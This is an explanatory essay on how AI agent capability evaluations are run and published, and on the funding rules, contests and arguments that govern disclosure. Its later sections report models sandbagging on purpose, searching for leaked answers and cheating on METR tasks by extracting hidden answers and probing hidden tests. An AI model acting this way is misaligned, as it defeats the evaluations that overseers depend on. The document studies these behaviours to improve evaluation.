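# Publishing what AI systems can do: results from publicly funded research and from private evaluations

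## What is a capability result, and who can decide to publish it?

A capability result is a finding about what an AI system can or cannot do, for example that it completes 40% of a set of programming tasks or fails to find a certain kind of flaw in software. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for such findings. Some appear in papers that anyone can read, some go only to the company that built the system, and many are published in part, with the score made public and the details withheld. People disagree about how much to publish, because a finding that helps software firms or regulators prepare may also help attackers see what has become possible or rival companies decide what to build next.

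Four computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign faced that choice in 2024. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 model a set of tools and the descriptions of 15 publicly known security flaws in real software. It exploited 13 of them within five tries. The team roughly estimated that a successful attack cost $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert. Such an agent could help defenders learn which known flaws actually expose a system, but it could also help criminals break in. The team told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI asked it not to release the prompt, the written instructions that steer the model. The paper therefore includes the success rates, the list of flaws and the tools, but the prompt is available only on request. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed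 Coefficient Giving, provided part of the funding.

The finding is out of date as a measure of what models can do. In *ExploitGym*, a much larger test from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Evaluators still have to decide, as the team did, what to release.

### How an agent evaluation works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it act, engineers put it inside a scaffold, a program that connects the model to the outside world. The model writes out an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs it and returns the output with a record of the earlier steps, and the model then writes the next action. Model and scaffold together make an agent. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" to mean a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps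 with little or no human oversight. A scaffold can be very simple. The one Fang and colleagues built took 91 lines of code.

In a hypothetical example, a university team wants to know whether an agent can break into a small office's network. It builds 20 tasks, each a sealed-off copy of such a network with one known flaw and a secret code word stored inside. The team puts a model in a plain scaffold with a limit of 30 actions and runs every task five times, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A script counts a run as a success if the agent submits the code word. Twelve of the 100 runs succeed, spread across 5 of the 20 tasks. The team can truthfully report a success rate of 12%, or of 25% if a task counts as solved when any of its five runs succeeds.

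Then the team reads the records of the failed runs. Many reached the action limit when the agent was partway into the network. In others, the agent lost track of passwords it had already found. The team raises the limit to 100 actions, gives the agent a file for notes and rewrites the prompt. This work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompting, tools or further training. In the second round, the agent succeeds in 41 runs across 13 tasks, which is 41% of runs and 65% of tasks. The team now has four true figures, from 12% to 65%, for how well the same model breaks into office networks on the same tasks.

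Real results show the same gap between counting runs and counting tasks. GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws (86.7%) in at least one run, but succeeded on only 40.0% of its individual runs. The first figure matters to an attacker who can retry for a few dollars, while a firm that wants to leave the tool unattended cares more about the second.

### What an evaluation produces

The score is the smallest part of what such a test yields. The table lists the rest, roughly from least to most revealing.

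| Product | What it contains | What Fang and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Share of tasks or runs that succeeded | Public |
| Method | Models, number of runs, tools, limits, scoring rules | Public in outline |
| Tasks | The problems themselves, with answers or scoring scripts | Public list of the 15 flaws |
| Transcripts | Step-by-step record of each run: the model's text, its commands, the replies | Not public, apart from descriptions of a few runs |
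| Agent's design | Prompts, code, division of work between parts | Framework and tools public; prompt and code not |
| Weaknesses found | Flaws that the test exposed in the target software, in a model's safeguards or in the agent itself | Agent's shortcomings public; the software flaws were public already |

The order is only rough. A list of tasks reveals little if every flaw on it is already in a public catalogue, but a great deal if the tasks are laboratory procedures for growing a pathogen. Tasks also lose their value once developers train on them, by accident or on purpose, which is partly why Song and colleagues want access to evaluation materials restricted. Some evaluators give the public, trusted bodies and the developer different parts of the list, which is called tiered disclosure.

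Transcripts can change how a score should be interpreted. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail a task but show a dangerous ability while attempting it, or may reach the right answer by a shortcut. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 model looked for a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata but did not find it, and the final score does not show the attempt.

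Withholding transcripts and prompts therefore makes a result harder for outsiders to check, as critics of the GPT-4 result soon found. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the security researcher Chris Rohlf's complaint that the team had not released its prompts, its code or the model's outputs. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, and the agent could search the web, so GPT-4 may have copied the attacks rather than worked them out. The transcripts would do much to settle the question, but outsiders did not have them. Fang and colleagues had the same problem with another group's hacking agent, which had done much worse than theirs. Its design was not public, so they could only guess that the prompt made the difference.

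Findings about what held an agent back are also sensitive because they can serve as a plan for the next agent. When the team took away the descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%. The agent tended to pick one type of attack and never go back to try others, and the team suggested that a planning step and helper agents would improve it. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues then built a group of agents to address that weakness, and reported in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that it could exploit real flaws unknown to it beforehand. The two papers show that diagnosing a weakness can quickly lead to a redesign, but several people worked on both, so they are not evidence that publication sped anyone else up.

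### Why a low score is weak evidence

If an agent completes a task and somebody has checked the transcript for shortcuts, the result shows that the agent can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so with the scaffold, prompt and budget used in the test. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the model's highest success rate under any setup that an attacker might plausibly find. A test measures the rate only for the one or two setups that the evaluator tried. Shortcuts and luck aside, the measured score is therefore a lower bound on that highest rate.

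Too few runs make this worse. If an agent fails 20 independent runs in a row, its true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. An agent with that success rate has about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't correct for a bad scaffold.

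In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how much the scaffold alone can affect results. He ran five models through three scaffolds on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect are counted as failures. Some of the gap may come from the tools, because one scaffold had a different set. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this.

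Larger differences turned up within months. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated its GPT-5.6 Sol model's poor result on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark's standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found an effect in the same direction when it tested a newer model on its own benchmark in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored at most 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold because it treats every company's model alike, which is a good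 reason when comparing models but a poor one when trying to find out what a model can do.

People tend to repeat such figures without the conditions under which they were measured. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many accounts, including TNW's own, put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard scaffold.

A model may also underperform on purpose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reproduces a passage of reasoning in which o3 proposes giving wrong answers to physics questions to avoid a penalty for doing too well. From the scores alone, such answers would look like ignorance of physics.

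It is difficult to judge from a paper how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, could check only whether researchers described their prompting, and a paper can pass that check even if poor prompts lowered the score. In the GPT-4 experiment, nine other models scored zero in the same framework. Eight of them were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Fang and colleagues thought these models were bad at using tools, but called for more research before anyone drew conclusions about what other models could do. A company or government that publishes a low score as reassurance should tell readers how the testers tried to elicit the capability, including the prompt, which Fang and colleagues withheld.

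### Who pays, who holds the findings, and who can block them

Government bodies pay for publicly funded research through grants, contracts or their own staff. University researchers on a grant normally hold their data and transcripts and decide when to submit a paper. The funder can delay or stop them only under the terms of the award or, if the state classifies the work, under secrecy law. A government body that runs the tests itself holds the findings and can decline to publish them. It may also have promised confidentiality to the company that lent it the model.

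When a charity funds research through a grant, the grantee usually holds the findings. Open Philanthropy gave out $25 million through a call it opened in 2023 for benchmarks of AI agents. Each project had to deliver a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. *Algorithmic Research Group* (Good Ventures, 2024) records one of these grants, which provided $1,052,500 for tests of how far agents can speed up AI research. A foundation can write conditions about publication into a grant and refuse to fund the grantee again, but it cannot classify results. It also may not know which results it wants withheld. In a second call, in 2025, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to develop guidance on disclosing results responsibly, including ways to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for developers to optimise.

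A private evaluation is a test whose findings go to the developer, a client or a government and are not published by default. The developer or client often pays for it, though philanthropy funds some evaluators. The evaluator and developer may both hold the results, but their contract can give the developer a right to review or block publication. Even without such a clause, the developer has influence over publication because it decides who can test an unreleased model, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding has reason to worry about losing future access. The main experiments in *ExploitGym* relied on access programmes of this sort. Open Philanthropy observed in 2025 that outside evaluators already had too little time and access, and that developers have an incentive to play down the risks of their models. Developers don't have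 this control over access to open-weight models, which testers can download without permission.

Many projects mix these arrangements. Open Philanthropy, a charity, paid for benchmarks such as LAB-Bench, for biology, and Cybench, for hacking. It noted that the British and American government institutes used them in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The people who wrote the tasks could publish them without asking either government, but they had no say over the scores.

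## What must publicly funded AI researchers publish today?

Most public funders attach publication conditions to their grants, and they wrote most of those conditions with journal articles in mind. Suppose a public grant had paid for the hypothetical test of agents on office networks. The team would have success rates, transcripts, tasks and a scaffold, but most funders' rules would require it to publish little or none of this unless it wrote a paper. No general rule would have required it to run the test. Some funders require frank reports on what worked and what failed, but they receive those reports in private.

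### Papers and the data behind them

American policy rests on *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022), a memo from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It recommended that agencies make the publications they fund, and the supporting data, freely available as soon as the publications appear. Agencies had until the end of 2025 to change their policies. The memo affects a great deal of research. *Impact of the 2022 OSTP Memo* (2022) reports that an average of 265,000 articles a year acknowledged federal funding between 2017 and 2021.

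If the office-network team publishes its success rates in a journal article, anyone can read them. Its transcripts probably count as supporting data, which the memo defines as the recorded factual material that other scientists would need to validate and replicate a finding. But the definition excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses, so a team could try to withhold a disappointing first round of runs by calling it preliminary. The memo doesn't require anyone to release software, so the team can keep its scaffold private.

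A team that never writes a paper has to disclose far less. Nelson asked agencies to plan for sharing data that no paper uses, but let them decide how and when to share it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, applies its own data policy whether or not a publication uses the data. The National Science Foundation requires a short public summary at the end of each grant, but the researchers write it and choose what to include.

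Since 2025, agencies have also had to follow an executive order on "Gold Standard Science", whose principles include accepting negative results. SPARC, a coalition that campaigns for open research, notes that agencies used their plans under the order to show how public access serves those principles. A scientist who wants to publish a failed test can cite the order, but outsiders can't use it to force a reluctant scientist to publish.

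The European Union's written rules go further. Researchers funded by Horizon Europe, its main research programme, must make their articles open access immediately and manage their data on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". They must also disseminate their results as soon as feasible. The programme defines results broadly enough to include data and know-how of any kind, so success rates and failures both count. Some calls for proposals also require researchers to give access to any data or other results needed to validate a paper's conclusions.

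Security rules and the grantee's "legitimate interests", which include commercial ones, override all these duties. A firm in an EU-funded project that found its agent much weaker than advertised could argue that publishing the score would hurt its sales. The agreement requires the firm to have a reason for not publishing, which American policy does not, but the firm is the first to judge whether its reason is good enough.

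UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most British public research money, has a narrower rule. Articles submitted since April 2022 must be free to read on publication. The rule also covers papers in most conference proceedings, which matters because AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Each article must include a statement about access to the underlying data, but the data can be closed. The open-access policy doesn't require grantees to release their agents' code or report tests they left out.

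### A freedom to publish, with limits

The best-known American rule on this subject protects researchers who want to publish. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from the development and production of goods. When the White House (1985) announced the directive, it promised that the products of fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

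If national security requires secrecy, the government is supposed to classify the work. COGR, an association of American research universities, explained in 2001 that agencies should review a project for possible classification before they fund it, so that researchers would know before they began whether their work was classified. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in a 2008 memo, which universities circulated under the AAU title *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

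Under NSDD-189, the government shouldn't stop a university from publishing any kind of capability result, or the code and transcripts that go with it, but the directive doesn't require the university to publish anything. It makes an exception for restrictions that Congress has written into law. An article from the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole for renewed controls. Congress later used a statute to move all satellites, including research satellites, out of the Commerce Department's export rules and into a stricter regime.

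The definition also creates a difficulty for anyone who tests companies' models. Stanford University warns in *Fundamental Research* (2021) that work does not qualify as fundamental research if there are restrictions on disseminating its results. If the office-network team accepted a developer's right to block its findings in return for early access to a model, it could lose the protection, and export controls might then apply to its work. A team that chooses to withhold a prompt, as Fang and colleagues did with their hacking agent, has not given up its right to publish.

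### Reports that go only to the funder

British grant terms show that a funder can learn much that the public does not. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs a fund called the Alignment Project for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI is part of a government department, DSIT, which requires monthly reports on the grants it finances itself. These reports track performance measures that both sides agree at the start. If the measures include an agent's success rate, the department will learn the rate even if it is low.

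The same agreement defines confidential information broadly, to include anything the parties develop in the course of the funded work, except what is already public or what someone develops independently. That could cover unpublished scores or transcripts, so a grantee who expects to publish awkward findings has good reason to settle what can be published before signing. Other funders in the Alignment Project may set different terms.

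The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK government body that funds high-risk research. Its *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) requires grantees to give the agency details of all their results and allow its staff to visit. ARIA treats what it learns as the grantee's confidential information. It may publish a summary of the agreement with the confidential parts removed, and it may disclose more if it reasonably thinks its public functions call for it. ARIA publishes grant letters, such as *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world* (2025), so outsiders can see a project's terms more easily than its findings.

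A journalist can't use the Freedom of Information Act to ask ARIA for those findings, because the Act doesn't apply to the agency. It does apply to British universities, so the journalist may do better to ask a university that received a grant, although the Act has exemptions for unfinished research and commercial interests. ARIA's terms require a university that receives such a request about a grant to notify ARIA and let it comment before disclosing anything.

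The table sets out how each of these rules treats the things an agent evaluation produces.

| Rule | Capability results | Failed or unflattering tests | Agent code | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public-access policy | Public if in a paper | Mostly only if a paper relies on them | Not required | Probably public as data behind a paper |
| NSDD-189 | Free to publish, no duty | Free to publish, no duty | Free to publish, no duty | Free to publish, no duty |
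| Horizon Europe | Public, with exceptions for security and legitimate interests | Public in principle, same exceptions | Information about it if readers need it to check a paper | Open as data, same exceptions |
| UKRI open-access policy | Public if in a paper | Not required | Not required | Paper must state whether others can get them |
| AISI grants financed by DSIT | To the funder, if the agreed measures include them | To the funder, if the agreed measures include them | May be confidential | May be confidential |
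| ARIA standard grants | To ARIA in confidence | To ARIA in confidence | Details to ARIA in confidence | Details to ARIA in confidence |

None of these rules governs the tests that government bodies themselves run on companies' models.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A funder can still demand openness for a particular programme. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, did so in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Competitors built agents, which DARPA calls cyber reasoning systems, to find and repair flaws in software. Each system received the code of a real open-source program in which the organisers had planted flaws. Without human help, it had to find a flaw, prove that the flaw existed, for example with an input that triggered it, and write a patch. According to CyberSecAI's *AIxCC Finalists and Tools Comparison*,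 some teams added language models to established program analysis tools, while others built their systems around the models.

The semifinals reduced the field from 42 competitors to seven, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security firm that came second. Each of the seven received $2 million to continue (DARPA, 2024). The final awarded another $8.5 million to the top three teams, bringing the contest's total prizes to more than $29 million by DARPA's count.

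DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinals a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later published a correction, which raised the discovery rate from 77% to 86%.

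These totals combine the work of seven systems, so they overstate what a user could expect from any one of them. Trail of Bits reported that its system found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. A software firm deciding whether to install one system should look at figures like those. The combined totals are more useful for judging what the whole field could do in August 2025.

The cost figures are harder to use. DARPA's announcement gives $152 as the approximate average cost per competition task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the same sum as the cost of each success. The presentation puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing that total by $152 gives about 2,400, several times the roughly 350 possible pairings of seven teams with about 50 challenges. Neither document includes the calculation, so the $152 is at best a rough guide to what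 such work costs.

DARPA required the seven finalists, unlike most grantees, to release their systems under a recognised open-source licence. Four systems came out on the day of the announcement, and DARPA has since confirmed the release of the rest. It also promised to release the challenges, the software that ran the contest and the data recorded during it. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that finding and fixing flaws by existing methods is slow and expensive and depends on too few people, while attackers already use AI. Open release would give defenders the tools at once. The agency also wanted other researchers to experiment with the systems and improve them.

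Other researchers have used the release. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the contest, examines the systems to explain why some did better than others, which could not be learned from the scoreboard alone. After the contest, the teams used their systems on important open-source software, work for which DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside another $1.4 million. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the payments ended in March 2026. This is good evidence that the systems work outside a contest, but much weaker evidence in favor of open release, since the teams could have done the same work with private code.

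DARPA doesn't impose these terms on every agent it funds. Medra, which builds automated laboratories, announced a DARPA-funded project to turn scientists' goals into experiments that machines can run, but its press release gives no success rates.

### ARIA's AI scientists

In October 2025 ARIA invited proposals from anyone who already had a working "AI scientist", an agent that can form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, interpret the data and write a report. It planned to fund five or six projects, but after receiving 245 applications, its largest response to any call, it doubled the budget to £6 million and chose 12 (ARIA, *AI in Science*). The teams come from universities and companies in the UK, the US and continental Europe. Their projects include work on drugs for Alzheimer's disease, cancer vaccines, battery life and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals used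 in displays.

ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) is unusually good at revealing what an agent can't do, because each team must attempt both a base problem that it expects its system to solve and an extension problem that the system may fail. The terms include regular meetings with ARIA and a visit to check that the AI is doing the work. The final report must make clear what the humans did. When an applicant asked whether payment depended on success, ARIA replied that it wanted fair reporting and would need evidence of the work even if an experiment had failed.

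ARIA requires these teams to report on what their agents can do, which goes further than an open-access rule would. But it also listed extra measures that would interest it, such as the time an agent takes to reach an insight or the number of experimental steps it can plan accurately, and let each team choose which of these to report. If the twelve teams choose different measures, their results will be hard to compare.

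The public has a much weaker claim. ARIA used service contracts for these projects, with terms that the applicants proposed. ARIA's required conditions give it a permanent right to use the reports internally and to publish a summary of the outcomes without confidential information. They don't oblige the team to publish, and they let the team keep the AI system. Some teams may choose to share more. Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli of Lila Sciences, an American company in the programme, says in Infobae's *El Reino Unido liderará la automatización de experimentos científicos con 12 proyectos* (2026) that the grant will let the firm document its system so that others can reproduce and extend it.

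The projects were due to begin in January 2026 and deliver their final reports within nine months. ARIA's list of publications on the programme contains interviews, announcements and articles about individual projects, but no report on how the 12 systems did on their base and extension problems. Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, mentions early successes, including cancer vaccines designed by AI, in the Foresight Institute podcast *Ant Rowstron on What happens when you let an AI run*. The accompanying summary has no data on how often the systems failed.

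ARIA has been much more open about an agent of its own. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), ARIA staff built a simple AI scientist called Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature. Albert had up to 24 hours to discover the laws by experiment. In the chemistry world, it found all five laws when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two when it used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With either model, it found no more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

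ARIA published its method along with the scores, including two choices that make the scores look better: it counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws. It also admitted that in early runs some agents had tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting. It withheld the details of the worlds so that future models could not learn them in training. ARIA did all of this voluntarily. It had less at stake than its grantees because it has no AI scientist to sell.

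### What medicine requires

The law on clinical trials is an example of a real duty to report. A 2007 American statute requires the sponsors of most drug and medical device trials to register each trial publicly within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must generally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The duty applies to companies as well as grantees, even if the treatment didn't work or nobody writes a paper.

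Earlier practice shows why the failures matter. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the US drug regulator's files with what medical journals had published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Journals had not published 22 of the other 36, and had published 11 in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought almost every trial had succeeded.

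A similar register for agents would have required the office-network team to record its tasks, action limit and way of counting successes before the first run. Unlike the medical model, it should allow evaluators to improve their prompts between rounds. A drug company that changes its main outcome halfway through a trial is probably hiding something, but good elicitation requires improving the prompt after a poor first round. The register should record these changes so that readers can see that the 65% came after a 25%, and what the team did in between.

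Many trial sponsors disobey the medical law. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked more than 4,200 trials whose results were due. They reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41% had met the deadline, 23% had reported late and the rest had not reported at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the authorities had not imposed any by then. Public funding did not ensure compliance. A government audit in 2022 of 72 trials funded by NIH found that about half had reported late or not at all.

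Even so, the register let people count these failures. No one could count them for publicly funded AI agents, because there is no list of the evaluations whose results should have been reported.

The comparison with clinical trials has limits. Patients take risks in a trial, so the sponsor owes them something in return, but agent evaluations often have no human participants. A trial also has a clear beginning and end, whereas an engineer may rerun an agent dozens of times in an afternoon. And some findings about a hacking agent could help criminals, which is rarely true of findings about a failed antidepressant. A register would make most sense for large, formal evaluations that a funder has already agreed to pay for, with some way to withhold dangerous details.

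### Are taxpayers owed the results?

Advocates of open access often argue that the public should not have to pay twice for the same research. Oklahoma State University Library's *Public Access Plans & Guidance* likewise describes the 2022 memo as a way to give Americans free access to research their taxes supported. The argument applies at least as strongly to failures as to successes. Taxpayers who hear only about the AI agents that worked can't tell whether the money was well spent, and another agency may pay to repeat an experiment that already failed.

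One reply is that taxpayers also pay for codebreaking and weapons design, and few of them expect to read the results. On this view, they are entitled to have their money used well, which sometimes requires secrecy. NSDD-189 itself permits classified research, and US policy on dual-use research, which took shape around a dispute over bird-flu papers, allows other precautions. Published results also reach many people who paid nothing, including foreign rivals and criminals. Judging by ARIA's terms, a company may also be unwilling to bring its best system to a public programme if it has to reveal how the system works.

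This reply shows that paying for research doesn't always create a right to see all of it. But it is a much weaker defence of present practice, in which most unpublished results are secret by default. An official who classifies a project has to decide that the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks, but nobody makes that judgement when a grantee never writes up a disappointing test. The taxpayer argument justifies requiring a reason for withholding a result, even if the public learns only that the result exists and why it can't see the rest.

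The argument that taxpayers should see what they paid for can't settle which parts of an evaluation to release, since they paid for the dangerous transcript as well as the headline score. It also doesn't cover philanthropic grants or private evaluations, though the public may need those findings just as much. For publicly funded work, the easiest time to decide what will be published is before the money is awarded. DARPA's finalists knew that they would have to release their systems and still competed for prizes in the millions. ARIA could have asked its 12 teams for a public version of each final report, and with 245 applicants it was in a good position to insist.

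## Do published results help society prepare more than they speed up AI development?

Supporters of publication also argue that published results help governments, companies and the public prepare, and that this benefit outweighs the harm from any speed the results add to AI development. This argument depends on the effects of publication, so it applies whoever paid for the research. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) sets out the best-known version. Paul Christiano then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and its evaluation team, ARC Evals, had asked him to make his views public. ARC Evals later became METR, an organisation that tests AI companies' models.

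Christiano wanted evaluators to release their tasks, their results and descriptions of where agents did well or badly, and even small improvements in an agent's design if these were hard to separate from the results. ARC Evals was more cautious when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 1 August 2023, leaving out transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano wrote that it should eventually share much more.

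### Why understanding might be worth the extra speed

A company that underestimates its own model will probably take too few precautions. For example, how much it should spend on protecting the model from thieves depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a careful company can go wrong if it mistakenly believes its model can't distinguish a test from real use. Christiano also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless a serious accident came first. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, though he admitted the effect was hard to quantify.

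He then gave several reasons to think that publication does little to speed up AI development. Engineers who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so people outside the field learn the most from published results. The developers most eager to build AI were already short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so making more people eager to build it would have a limited effect. People also tend to come up with ideas whether or not anyone publishes them. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, several people had independently discovered that it did better if it wrote out its reasoning first.

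Christiano's last reason was that slower progress later would partly offset faster progress now. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, many easy improvements, which he compared to "dry tinder", would remain to be found. Once agents became profitable, companies would quickly find them all, when the models were more dangerous. If researchers found some of them early, fewer would remain for companies to find then.

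### Working through the numbers

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a later day would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because safety researchers would by then be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He thought the difference could be larger, especially for policy.

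If a day lost now counts as 1, gaining half a day later, when days are worth twice as much, counts as 0.5 × 2 = 1, so his central guesses break even. He called the trade "probably" positive, which makes sense only if a later day is worth somewhat more than two present ones. The table shows the results for other inputs.

| Days given back later | Value of a later day | Net result, in present days |
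|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0 | Any | −1 |
| −0.25 | 2 | −1.5 |

The last row is a real possibility. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that speeding up every part of AI by a day must bring powerful AI exactly one day closer, so the average offset from slower progress later is zero across all kinds of progress. The offset is larger than average in neglected areas and smaller in heavily funded ones. He put it above zero for software and well below zero for computing hardware.

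These figures cover only the harm from speeding up AI development. He also made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as that harm. He didn't derive this ratio from his other figures, and it doesn't fit them very well, because if the harms and benefits of acceleration cancel out, there is no net harm to multiply.

Publishing could still be worthwhile if none of the time came back, depending on how much repayment he had assumed. If a quarter of a day comes back at double value, a day of acceleration is a net loss of 0.5 days, and benefits of 5 to 10 times that are worth 2.5 to 5 days. Without repayment, the loss rises to 1 day, and publishing is still clearly worthwhile. But if he had assumed that 0.45 days come back at double value, the net loss is only 0.1 days and the benefits are worth 0.5 to 1 day, so without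 repayment publishing at best breaks even. He didn't say which assumption is closer to his own, and anyone relying on the 5-to-10 figure would need to know that.

### A survey of people who might have objected

Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, faced the same question in 2023, before the foundation offered its grants for agent benchmarks. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were larger. She also worried about the unilateralist's curse, which can arise when any one of several people can act alone. The one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimated the benefits. Suppose ten groups each hold a finding that would do harm if published, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their judgements are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one group publishes.

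One remedy is to ask other well-informed people and hold back if most of them object. Cotra sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the grants, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first instincts were less favourable, with 16 liking the plan and 11 feeling torn.

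Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four who had no idea, feared that evaluations would give people a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found dangerous capabilities, and would have preferred that the effort go into hard limits on AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, leaned positive, but his answer depended on what was funded. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million project to train models on a large variety of games, but probably good to fund training runs costing less than $1 million.

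One reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over grants in the field. She chose who received her survey email, and she opened it by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. The replies weren't anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to be polite. Cotra was also married to Christiano, and she noted that ARC Evals could not apply because of this.

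This is a good objection to treating the 25 favourable answers as 25 independent judgements. It is weaker against Cotra's own question, which was whether a majority would want to stop her. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. That majority would disappear only if at least two of the favourable respondents had also hidden their real view. But the survey asked about paying for measurements in 2023, and a person could support that and still want some of the results kept private.

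### Agents turned out to cheat

Christiano was also relaxed about faster progress in agents because he thought they were unusually safe. He had in mind programs like AutoGPT, which used a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out one by one. People can read the steps, and the model picks each one because a person would probably approve of it. Such an agent has no numerical target to hit by illegitimate means, which researchers call reward hacking. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

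Habryka disagreed at the time. He expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks and reward them for the outcome, which would make them much harder to audit. He was closer to the truth. By January 2026, two methods were making agents better, according to *2026* by the venture capital firm Sequoia. One was designing scaffolds, which is roughly what Christiano had in mind. The other was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model during training for doing well. Thomas Kwa, who helped write METR's best-known paper, noted in spring 2025 that recent models "really like to reward hack" (*All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*). He took this as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that is useless in realistic work. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of AI systems cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores.

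A year later, cheating prevented METR from reliably measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. It considered none of its three estimates reliable: 11.3 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

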